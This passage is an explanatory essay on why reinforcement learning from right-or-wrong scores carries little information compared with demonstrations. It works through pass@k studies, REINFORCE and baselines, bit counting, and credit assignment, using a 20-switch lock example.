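A pretrained model has already learned from text which continuations are likely, so its first attempts aren't random. If it gives each token of a correct 20-token answer a probability of 80%, it will produce the whole answer about 1.2% of the time, or once in 87 attempts. That is often enough for it to learn from a critic that only marks answers right or wrong. The model still has to produce worse answers too, as Barto and Dietterich's argument implies, but it searches only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

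If pretraining leaves a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer, in practice every attempt will score 0 and training will have no correct answers to reinforce. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mostly makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The problems covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

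The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model given many attempts may guess a numerical answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. In one set of school mathematics problems, 25 fell into this group, and the model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

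Like the greedy learner, the trained models came to favor the kinds of solution that had already scored well. Other kinds became rarer, including some that would have solved other problems. But a lack of variety doesn't explain everything. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, it still did worse than the base model at high k. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped only slightly.

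Learning from a teacher had a different effect. A model trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well above its base model at both low and high k. This makes sense because a demonstration can contain a solution that the learner would practically never have tried. However, DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't rule out that scores can produce such solutions in a larger model with more training.

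The dispute also depends on what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that the base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which is a practical number to run. That is a fair answer if the question is where the ability came from. It matters less to a user who cannot tell which of 1,024 answers is correct, because for that user a model that is usually right the first time is a great improvement.

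Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. They point out that programs trained on Atari games and Go discovered new strategies. A Go program that plays against itself always has some success to learn from, because one side wins however badly both play. A language model given a problem far beyond its ability may score zero on every attempt. In principle, practice on easier problems could raise its chances on harder ones until it starts to succeed. But Yue and colleagues saw the opposite on Minerva, where the trained model failed every attempt on more problems than the base model did.

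A reply from June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reports that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. The method first samples repeatedly to find problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

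The reply contradicts Yue and colleagues less than its title suggests. The teacher's guidance introduces the new reasoning patterns, and the scores make the model use them more reliably. This fits what Yue and colleagues found when a model learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. If the same training raised pass@256 without the teacher's help, it would cast serious doubt on their claim about learning from scores.

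## How much a score teaches compared with a correct answer

A learner that rarely succeeds needs many attempts before a critic can reward a success. Its chance of success also determines how much it learns from each attempt on average. For a question with exactly one right answer, we can derive this relationship in one line of calculus.

### One question with one right answer

A program has a fixed list of possible answers to a question, and only the answer y is correct. With a teacher, training raises ln π(y), so the program steps along the gradient ∇ln π(y). With a critic that gives 1 for y and 0 for anything else, the expected reward is simply π(y), so the program steps along ∇π(y). Since the slope of ln x is 1/x,

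∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ln π(y).

As in the next-token guessing game, the critic's average push has the same direction as the teacher's but is smaller, because it is multiplied by π(y). In the digit example, π(y) is 0.3, so the teacher's pushes of +0.7 for the 7, −0.5 for the 1 and −0.2 for the 9 shrink to +0.21, −0.15 and −0.06.

A learner that has only a critic must estimate this average from its own guesses. One way is REINFORCE, an algorithm Williams published in 1992. The program draws an answer a, receives the reward r(a), and changes its parameters in proportion to r(a) ∇ln π(a). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the gradient as the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the reward as how good the answer was. A right guess produces the same update as a label would, while a wrong guess earns a reward of 0 and so produces no update.

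With 1,000 equally likely answers, the expected update from one scored try is 1,000 times smaller than the update from a teacher, and a single try leaves the program unchanged 99.9% of the time. After 1,000 tries, there is still a 37% chance that the program has learned nothing. It needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of guessing right at least once.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the result as no learning signal most of the time, followed by an outsized jump. The jump is large compared with the average update, but it's only as big as the update from one label. It becomes too big if the designer has multiplied the step size by 1,000 to make up for the small average update.

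Changing the step size also doesn't correct the unequal weight that a critic's updates give to easy and hard questions. Suppose the program has a 50% chance of answering one question correctly and a 0.1% chance on another. A teacher's updates follow ∇ln π(y) for both questions. A critic's average updates multiply that gradient by 0.5 for the easier question and by 0.001 for the harder one, so the easier question gets 500 times as much weight.

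*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to restore some of the lost weight. The program makes N attempts at each question, adds up the gradients of the successful ones, and divides by the number of successes instead of by N. The average push then equals the teacher's push multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For the question with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, the average push is 1.6% of the teacher's with 16 attempts and 63% with 1,000. A learner can thus recover most of what a label would have given it if it makes enough attempts, but it still gets nothing if they all fail.

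Researchers disagree about whether the weight needs restoring. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training methods differ only in which increasing function of the success probability they maximise. REINFORCE maximises the probability itself, and dividing by the number of successes comes close to maximising its logarithm. A flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under any of these functions, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another one to the plain probability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports better results than standard methods on every model and task tested. Real models have limited capacity and training time, so the weights can matter in practice even if the optimum is the same.

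### What a baseline repairs

Suppose the critic adds 100 to every score, so the right answer gets 101 and every other answer gets 100. The best answer and the average gradient stay the same, but each wrong guess now produces an update 100 times as large as the update from a label, and it makes the mistake more likely. These updates cancel out only over a huge number of tries.

The usual repair is to subtract a *baseline* b, typically the average reward, so that the update becomes (r(a) − b) ∇ln π(a). An answer that scores below average then becomes less likely. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, because

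Σ π(a) ∇ln π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The baseline changes only the variance, which measures how far single updates scatter around their average.

For a question with two equally likely answers, the baseline removes all the scatter. The label pushes the right answer up by ½ and the wrong one down by ½. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a right guess produces this same push and a wrong guess produces none. With a baseline of ½, a right guess produces half the push. A wrong guess now has a reward of −½, so it also pushes the right answer up and the wrong one down by half as much as the label does. Every try therefore gives the same update, and doubling the step size makes the critic's update equal to the teacher's.

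With 1,000 equally likely answers, the best baseline is 0.001, which removes only about 0.1% of the variance. A wrong guess now lowers that answer by about 0.001 and raises each of the other 999, including the right one, by about a millionth. The typical scatter of a single update is still about 32 times the size of the average update. A baseline therefore lets the learner learn from wrong guesses and corrects for an awkward scoring scale, but it can't identify the right answer among those the learner hasn't tried.

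In language-model training, the baseline is often the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the rewards equal the average and the update is zero.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the average update. In the idealised version that Davis and Recht analyse, the average update towards an answer with a 0.1% chance is about 32 times weaker than the teacher's, rather than 1,000 times. But about 98% of real groups of 16 attempts at such a question will contain no correct answer.

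### The same case in bits

The size of an update depends on the algorithm, so to compare the feedback itself, one can measure how much uncertainty it removes. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An event of probability q has a surprise of −log₂ q bits, and the information in a piece of feedback is the average surprise over its possible values, weighted by probability.

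This calculation assumes that the learner's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gives a probability of 0.1% are right once in a thousand times. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the label then contains log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. The verdict on one guess is "right" once in a thousand times, with a surprise of 9.97 bits, and "wrong" otherwise, with a surprise of only 0.0014 bits. The average is

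0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

| Equally likely answers | Average push from a 0-or-1 reward, compared with a label | Bits in the label | Bits in the verdict on one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 9.97 | 0.011 |

When a question has two possible answers, a right-or-wrong verdict gives the same information as the correct label, but the average update from the verdict is only half as large. REINFORCE without a baseline learns nothing from failures, even though a failure here is as informative as a success.

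A reply with two possible values can give a full bit of information even when there are 1,000 candidates, if it rules out half of them, as "too high" does in the number-guessing game. Being told whether a single answer is right or wrong gives a full bit only if the learner has a 50% chance of being right.

The label's advantage is exactly the information that "wrong" leaves out. If the learner guesses a, then

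bits in the label = bits in the verdict + (1 − π(a)) × bits still missing after "wrong".

With 1,000 possible answers, the verdict lacks 0.999 × log₂ 999, or about 9.95 bits, of the information in the label. With two answers it lacks nothing, because "wrong" leaves only one candidate. In the digit example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the label contains 1.49 bits on average, and the verdict contains 0.91 bits if the program draws its guess from those probabilities.

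### A popular comparison that mixes two measures

Popular explanations often plot both kinds of feedback against p, the learner's chance of giving the right answer. For the label they use −log₂ p, and for the verdict they use

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The label provides more information than the verdict when p is below 0.5, and less when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.9, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the verdict, so the critic seems to provide three times as much information as the teacher.

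On average, a verdict of right or wrong can't give more information than the label, because anyone who has the label can work out the verdict. Comparing −log₂ p for the label with the verdict's formula is a mistake. The first measures surprise only when the answer the learner thought 90% likely is correct, while the second averages over both outcomes, including the rare and surprising "wrong". If the label's surprise is averaged too, it comes to 0.47 bits when there is one other possible answer, the same as the verdict. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 999 other answers, the label gives about 1.47 bits.

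The correction doesn't change the main conclusion that a verdict contains very little information when success is rare, or the practical advice people draw from it. To get the most out of right-or-wrong marks, a designer should choose problems that the learner solves about half the time. Games against an equally strong opponent meet this condition automatically.

Some people go further and argue that a learner must spend most of its training at very low success rates. They assume that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, so going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes as much as going from one in 100 to one in 10. They base this on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction loss falls with more computation. These laws don't establish how quickly a success rate rises when the model learns from scores.

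### One mark for thousands of tokens

So far each attempt has been a single answer, but a language model working on a hard problem may write thousands of tokens before the critic gives it one score.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, estimates that policy-gradient methods, the family to which REINFORCE belongs, learn roughly one bit per episode, however long the episode is. Supervised learning gets an amount that grows with the number of tokens. The argument runs as follows:

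1. A policy-gradient update is a direction multiplied by a number, the reward minus the baseline.
2. The learner computes the direction from its own attempt, so the direction contains no new information about what the critic rewards.
3. Any such information must therefore come through the number.
4. If that number can take only a few values, it can contain only a few bits.

In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the marks provide at most 320,000 bits over the whole training run. The actual limit may be lower, because the critic marks attempts against an answer key, and the marks together can't convey more about the right answers than the key does. If each answer is worth 10 bits, the key contains about 100,000 bits.

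The company predicted from this estimate that reinforcement learning would need few trainable numbers. It tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The smallest version added about 3 million trainable numbers to a model with 8 billion weights, and it did as well on mathematics problems as training the whole model. This result is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, because 3 million numbers can store far more than 320,000 bits.

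Thinking Machines also notes that one bit is a maximum, and that a learner whose attempts never succeed gets none. It adds that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A learner that also predicts what it will observe, and so builds a model of its surroundings, could learn much more from the same episode.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how many bits of information a model can learn per token. The most it can learn from each token of text is about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11. For most of pretraining it's about 3, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

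For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes attempts of more than 10,000 tokens with a pass-or-fail mark at the end, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest tasks he guesses a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. These figures are rough because AI companies rarely publish the real lengths. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary text carries about one bit per token rather than three, but the difference hardly matters because either figure is thousands or millions of times higher than the one for reinforcement learning.

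A more detailed score could convey more information, in theory up to 32 bits for a 32-bit number, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. A single score also doesn't show which part of a long attempt went wrong. Zhao (2026) points out in *Why Code, Why Now* that a failed test doesn't show where or why a program failed, whereas an example program supplies a correct token at every position.

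### A small memorisation experiment

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small test of these ideas. A simple network had to learn one randomly chosen number between 1 and N. When given the number itself as the target, it needed 2 episodes at every value of N. When told only whether its guess was right or wrong, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

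These results illustrate the arithmetic but don't test it, because there is nothing to generalise and the learner can only guess until it hits the number. They show why "one bit per episode" can mislead. For N = 100 the label contains 6.6 bits, so if each verdict contained a full bit, the critic's learner would need about seven times as many episodes as a learner given the label. It needed about 65 times as many. The verdict on a first guess contains only 0.08 bits, which implies a factor of about 80, much closer to the observed one.

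In another version, the reward depended on how close the guess was. Distance is far more informative than "wrong", but the network still took about 7,000 episodes for N = 10 and hadn't succeeded after 10,000 for larger values of N. The post attributes this to the network settling for partial credit. Whatever the cause, a learner can't use information in the feedback if its algorithm can't extract it. The post also reports an attempt to repeat the test with language models. Only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, probably because the settings were poorly chosen.

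### Few bits, but perhaps the right ones

Training on scores works surprisingly well given how little information they contain. A pretrained language model can go from barely managing a task to doing it reliably within a few hundred or a few thousand updates.

One explanation is that most of the information in a demonstration has little to do with the task. At one bit per token, a worked solution of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,000 bits, but many of them concern wording, layout and the order of routine steps. A mark concerns only whether the attempt succeeded, which is what the designer cares about. If a model already knows how to solve school mathematics problems step by step but often gives an answer without working through the steps, it needs very little information to learn which habit earns better marks.

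In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful update to a language model can be. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, and chose a few fixed patterns of change to its weights. Training could adjust only how strongly to apply each pattern. With 13 of these strengths, stored in 16 bits each, everything the model learned had to fit into 208 bits.

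Baseline accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, was 76%. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised it to 91% and supervised fine-tuning to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with updates of at least a million numbers.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how each method separates signal from noise. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, the features that help it succeed correlate with high rewards. Irrelevant features, such as a turn of phrase, appear in good and bad attempts alike, so their effects cancel out. A demonstration comes with no rewards to compare, so the model has to treat every token as equally worth copying. If it has only 208 bits to learn with, it will use many of them on style. This explanation fits the results, but Morris and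 colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

The two models also differed in the source of their training solutions, not just the kind of feedback. The supervised model copied solutions it hadn't written, while the other learned from its own attempts. Morris and colleagues caution that supervised training on the model's own outputs might give different results. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen in its main mathematics experiments for a similar reason. Llama models improved much less than Qwen models from tiny updates, and barely improved at all with fewer than five trained parameters.

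The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In a separate experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and used a baseline from earlier work, in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. Training thirteen numbers raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15, but accuracy on a harder set of competition problems rose from 30% to 54.5%. The model could hardly have stored much new mathematics in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and mainly changed its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

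A model that trains on its own correct attempts wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information it gets is whether the critic accepted each one, which is at most one bit per attempt. Some people count the target at every token as new information, and so expect the model to learn thousands of times faster than it would from marks alone. Because it often learns less in practice, they conclude that the marks must contain better information. But both methods receive the same marks, so their different results can show only that one method makes better use of them.

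When a model lacks the knowledge for a task, it can learn much more from demonstrations than from scores. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems in which a model has to diagnose why a GPU training run failed. Before any training on these problems, the model scored 0.311 on the hard ones. Fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers raised this to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO left it at 0.314.

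Fifteen steps is a very short run, so this doesn't show that scores could never have worked. But in the main experiment, 60 steps of GRPO after the demonstrations added only 0.22 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Sagtani and Garg found that the remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt at a problem. If all the attempts in a group get the same mark, none differs from the group's average, so GRPO has nothing to learn from.

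### What the ceiling rules out

Counting bits can show that a model could not learn some things from scores alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, the scores could have conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. That is far too little to hold the facts and vocabulary that a language model picks up from trillions of tokens of text, so a model trained on scores must get most of its knowledge from somewhere else.

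Within this limit, the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is. A model that memorised a million coin flips would store a million bits and be no better at anything else. Learning whether to check its work could matter more, even if that took only one bit. Zhao cites a related result that two datasets can contain the same total information but differ in how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find in them.

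Ord accepts that some information is more valuable than other information, and suggests that a scarcity of it will lead to a lack of breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to test, so a model that improves in one area usually improves in others. Reinforcement learning may produce great skill in the tasks that developers reward and little elsewhere. That is plausible, but narrow skill could also come from rewarding a narrow set of tasks, and counting bits can't distinguish between the two explanations.

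## Finding which step earned the score

When one score covers many choices, the learner also has to work out which of them earned it. This can make the search much longer. For example, a lock with 20 switches, each either up or down, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings, and only one of them opens it.

### A lock with 20 switches

A learner that sees a demonstration copies the setting and opens the lock on its first attempt. If a critic marks each switch right or wrong, the learner can start with any setting, flip the wrong switches, and open the lock by its second attempt.

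If the only feedback is whether the lock opened, each failed attempt rules out just one setting, so the learner needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Identifying the correct setting takes 20 bits of information, and the first attempt provides about 0.00002 bits.

Two other versions of the lock fall between these extremes. In one, a display shows how many switches are right but not which ones. The learner can flip one switch at a time and watch the count rise or fall, so it knows the whole setting after 20 attempts. In the other, the lock clicks when the first ten switches are right. The learner can search for those ten first and then for the other ten, and each search takes about 512 attempts.

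| Feedback | Attempts needed to open the lock |
|---|---|
| A demonstration | 1 |
| A verdict on each switch | at most 2 |
| The number of right switches | at most 21 |
| A click when the first ten are right | about 1,025 on average |
| Open or shut | about 524,000 on average |

The credit-assignment problem that Minsky named takes two forms. If the learner sets the switches one after another, it has to divide the credit among actions taken at different times. If a neural network sets all 20 at once, with one output per switch, it has to divide the credit among its outputs and the weights that produced them.

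### Credit among the parts of a network

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much slower a network learns when a single number has to guide all its parts. Their network multiplies N inputs by a table of weights to produce M outputs, so it has M × N weights. They compared three ways of training it to match known correct outputs:

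- *Gradient descent* uses the correct outputs to calculate how each weight should change.
- *Node perturbation* adds a little random noise to each output and checks whether the total error rises or falls. If the error falls, training moves the outputs in the direction of the noise, and if it rises, in the opposite direction.
- *Weight perturbation* does the same with noise on every weight.

Both perturbation methods use the correct outputs only to compute the total error, so the network learns from a score. When each method uses its best step size, node perturbation needs M times as many examples as gradient descent, where M is the number of outputs, and weight perturbation needs N times as many as node perturbation, where N is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the error falls to roughly a third of its starting value after about 20 examples with gradient descent, 500 with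 node perturbation and 10,000 with weight perturbation. Simulations of a network this size matched the calculated curves.

The slowdown comes from noise in the updates. A random change to 500 weights points mostly in directions unrelated to reducing the error. This irrelevant part is typically about √500, or 22, times as large as the useful part, and averaging it away takes about 500 samples.

With a small enough step size, all three methods produce identical learning curves, because the irrelevant changes cancel out before they affect performance. But gradient descent can take much larger steps and finish far sooner. *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (2005), the journal version, also cautions that the factors depend on the inputs and the task. When a network has few outputs, node perturbation can do about as well as gradient descent.

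When a large network is trained with REINFORCE, the method that makes rewarded answers more likely, only its actions are random. The training program can calculate exactly how each weight affected the probability of an action, so it doesn't have to test billions of weights by changing them at random. But it can't calculate which of the network's random choices, such as the tokens in a long answer, deserved the reward.

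### How a value function scores each move

A value function is a learned prediction of the reward still to come, and it can give the learner feedback before the attempt is over. When success earns 1 and failure 0, as with the lock, the value function predicts the chance of success.

Consider a smaller lock with three switches, which a learner sets at random, one after another. It keeps a prediction V for each position it might be in, and every prediction starts at 0. After each move, it shifts the old position's prediction a little towards the new one:

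V(old) ← V(old) + 0.1 × [V(new) − V(old)].

At the end of an attempt, the actual result takes the place of V(new). The predictions then develop as follows:

1. The learner opens the lock for the first time. The prediction for the position just before the last switch rises from 0 to 0.1.
2. On a later attempt, the learner reaches that position again. The prediction for the position one move earlier rises from 0 to 0.01, even if the learner then gets the last switch wrong.
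3. As this repeats, the predictions along the right path approach their true values for a random learner: 1/8 at the start, 1/4 after one right switch and 1/2 after two.

The learner can now score each move by the change in the prediction. A correct first switch raises the prediction by 1/8, and a wrong one lowers it by 1/8. The change is 1/4 up or down for the second switch and 1/2 for the third. These scores show whether each switch was right, although the lock only opened or stayed shut.

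Along the right path the changes add up to 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 7/8, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting prediction of 1/8. The intermediate predictions cancel out, so the policy that maximises the step scores is also the best at opening the lock. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. They score each action by its *advantage*, which is how much it raises the expected final reward above what a given policy would achieve from the same position. If the advantages are exact, the right policy scores highest whichever policy they are measured against, even a random one.

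Jia and colleagues prove that using predictions directly as step rewards can lead to a worse policy. A chess program rewarded after every move with its estimated chance of winning, rather than the change in that chance, would collect more reward by holding a winning position for fifty moves than by giving checkmate.

Engineers apply the same idea to language models. In *AutoPSV* (2024), a program learns from final answers alone to estimate how likely a partial solution is to end correctly. It then finds the first step where this estimate drops by more than a set amount and labels it the first error, so no person has to mark the steps.

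A value function can't help the learner find its first success. On the lock with 20 switches, every prediction stays at 0 until the lock opens, so the learner first has to make about half a million attempts.

Errors in the prediction also become errors in the feedback. If a chess program wrongly predicts that sacrificing a queen loses, it will penalise the winning move. In the analysis by Jia and colleagues, the reward that a learner may lose through such errors grows in proportion to the number of steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that if a learner first estimates the reward of each step from final scores and then uses those estimates to decide what to explore, it may never try the actions that would expose its mistakes. Their method avoids this by fitting the step rewards and the value function together.

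Accurate predictions can mislead too, because they measure how well a particular learner does from a position. An unusual but correct step in a proof may lower a model's chance of success only because the model is worse at continuing from it.

A program can estimate the value of a partial solution without learning a value function, by completing the solution many times and counting the successes. Emadi (2026) warns in *The Critical Horizon* that such completions tend to share mistakes. In a small test on school mathematics problems, the results had a correlation of about 0.49, so any number of completions gave only about as much information as two independent ones. This matters when the aim is an average over many problems. When the aim is to estimate the value of one partial solution, though, each new completion is an independent test, and the shared mistakes are part of what the learner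 wants to measure.

### Marking the answer or marking the steps

*Outcome supervision* judges only the final result, while *process supervision* judges each step. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on mathematical word problems in 2022. A 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues then led many developers to collect marks for individual steps.

In the later study, as described in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a language model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a second model, the verifier, learned to estimate how likely each solution was to be correct. With outcome supervision, the verifier trained on whether the final answer was right. With process supervision, people checked every step and the verifier learned to predict their judgements. Process supervision improved performance by about 8%, which by the review's estimate is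 equivalent to training with roughly eight times the computation.

The study shows that step marks make a better verifier, which isn't quite the same as showing that a model learns to solve problems faster from them. Process supervision also requires more judgements per case than outcome supervision. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a program that checks regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision requires an expert or another model to judge all 12 steps, while outcome supervision requires only the final verdict. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of judgements. On the lock, step marks would still do much better, since 20 verdicts replace about 524,000.

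A mark on a step is still evaluative feedback, because it doesn't give the right step. Marking a switch wrong does reveal the right position, but only because a switch has just two. Suppose the lock had 20 dials with ten positions each. A learner shown the combination could still open it at once, but marking a dial wrong would leave nine possible positions, and the learner might need ten attempts even with a mark on every dial. A step in a proof may have thousands of alternatives, and a learner that never tries a right one will only see its attempts marked wrong.

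A written comment can remove this limit by including the right step. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of a critique they preserve, from the full text to a single number, with process supervision in between.

A designer also has to decide how to combine the step marks. Emadi points out that adding them up rewards the wrong thing if one mistake spoils the result. A solution of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, has 99 right steps on average but only a 37% chance of containing no mistake. Among 50 solutions that a language model wrote to school mathematics problems, 16% scored at least 0.8 on their steps and still had the wrong answer. Rewarding only flawless solutions corrects the goal, but a learner that makes many mistakes will then rarely get any reward, as with the lock. Emadi proposes starting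 with the sum of the marks and gradually shifting to the stricter goal as the learner improves.

By 2025, the case for paying people to mark steps had weakened. Jia and colleagues point to methods like *AutoPSV*, which derive step marks from final answers, and to DeepSeek-R1, which learned directly from outcomes. Some developers also want step marks to help keep a model's reasoning safe. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, from May 2026, there had been no full theory of when process supervision helps. The paper proposes one for verifier training.

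### When the final score is enough

Jia and colleagues argue that learning from final scores needs at most moderately more data than learning from step rewards. Emadi proves that learning about early steps from final scores alone can take exponentially more data. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about the score and about what the learner can observe.

Jia and colleagues start with recorded attempts and assume that each attempt's total score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Their method searches for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then trains on those rewards as if a critic had supplied them. The display that counts correctly set switches fits this assumption exactly. Each attempt gives one equation with 20 unknowns, so a few dozen varied attempts are enough to solve for every switch.

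It's surprising that this works in general, because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel out. The method might overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate the next by 0.3, and the total would still fit. The proof relies on attempts that pass through the same position by different routes. If many routes lead into a position and many lead out, the totals fit only if the errors before and after it cancel for every combination of a route in and a route out. This is possible only if the error before the position is nearly the same on every route into it, and such an error doesn't affect which route looks best.

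The amount of data needed grows at most with the cube of the number of steps, and in proportion to a *coverage* ratio. This ratio is how often a policy takes an action in a given position divided by how often the recorded attempts do, in the worst case. On the counting lock, the best policy always sets switch 7 correctly and random attempts do so half the time, so the ratio is 2.

For the lock that only opens or stays shut, the reward comes entirely from the last switch, and only if the first 19 are right. The best policy makes that winning move every time, while random attempts make it once in 1,048,576 tries. The coverage ratio is therefore about a million, which is so large that the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

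Process supervision, as Jia and colleagues define it, wouldn't help here either. It shows the learner how much each step adds to the total, and the first 19 switches each add 0. A verdict on each switch would provide information that the lock's reward doesn't contain. The human step marks in Lightman and colleagues' study provide this kind of information, so the theorem doesn't show that the marks are unnecessary.

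Language models raise a further difficulty, because two attempts almost never pass through the same position if a position is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of entire attempts, which can be exponentially worse.

Emadi's argument starts from a step that is either good or bad, followed by later steps that work the same way in both cases. Each later step blurs the difference, since a good start can still go wrong and a bad one can recover. Let Δ² measure how different the two cases are right after the step, and let η be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. With d steps still to go, the number of final results needed to tell the two cases apart is at least about

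1/(η^d Δ²).

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million final results can provide information about steps up to about 110 before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. Doubling the number of results at η = 0.9 raises the limit by fewer than seven steps.

Emadi states that this setting lies outside the one Jia and colleagues studied, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. That removes the formal contradiction. But the lower bound applies to a learner that uses only the final results, and a learner that also observes the intermediate positions can sometimes do far better.

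Suppose an attempt is either on track or off track, has a 2.5% chance of switching between them at each of 100 steps, and succeeds if it ends on track. Starting on track gives a 50.3% chance of success, and starting off track gives 49.7%. A learner that sees only the results would need tens of thousands of attempts to find out which start is better. A learner that can also recognise the two conditions will see within a few attempts that they usually persist from one step to the next and that success comes from ending on track, so it can infer that starting on track is better. Learning a value function uses the same kind of information, because the prediction for each position is updated from the prediction for the next.

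Finding the step that earned the score therefore depends heavily on whether the learner can recognise that two positions are alike. Emadi notes that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" express the same content, and treats them as one position. A model that had learned to recognise such matches could combine evidence from many different texts. Emadi's numerical results closely match the predicted decay, but they come from artificial chains built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they don't show how quickly the signal decays in real reasoning.

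A weak signal also means that the early step makes little difference to the learner's current chance of success, though it may matter much more later. While the last 19 switches are set at random, getting the first one right raises the chance of opening the lock only from 0 to 1 in 524,288. Once the learner sets the other 19 correctly, the first switch determines whether the lock opens.

Learning from outcome feedback can be hard even when attempts are short. Chen and colleagues describe a family of two-step tasks in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step rewards as the number of unknown quantities in the reward grows. They also prove that the two kinds of feedback are nearly equivalent when a suitable coverage condition holds, even if the learner must explore for itself or receives only preferences between attempts.

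A designer can mark some steps along the way instead of every step or only the end. In Emadi's model, a check partway through shortens the distance that information about earlier steps has to travel. Evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the signal equally. Otherwise, checks work best closer together where the blurring is strongest. The click after ten switches is one such check, and it reduces the average search from about 524,000 attempts to 1,025. With clicks after five, ten and fifteen switches, the average would be 66.

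## Learning from one's own attempts and from another's examples

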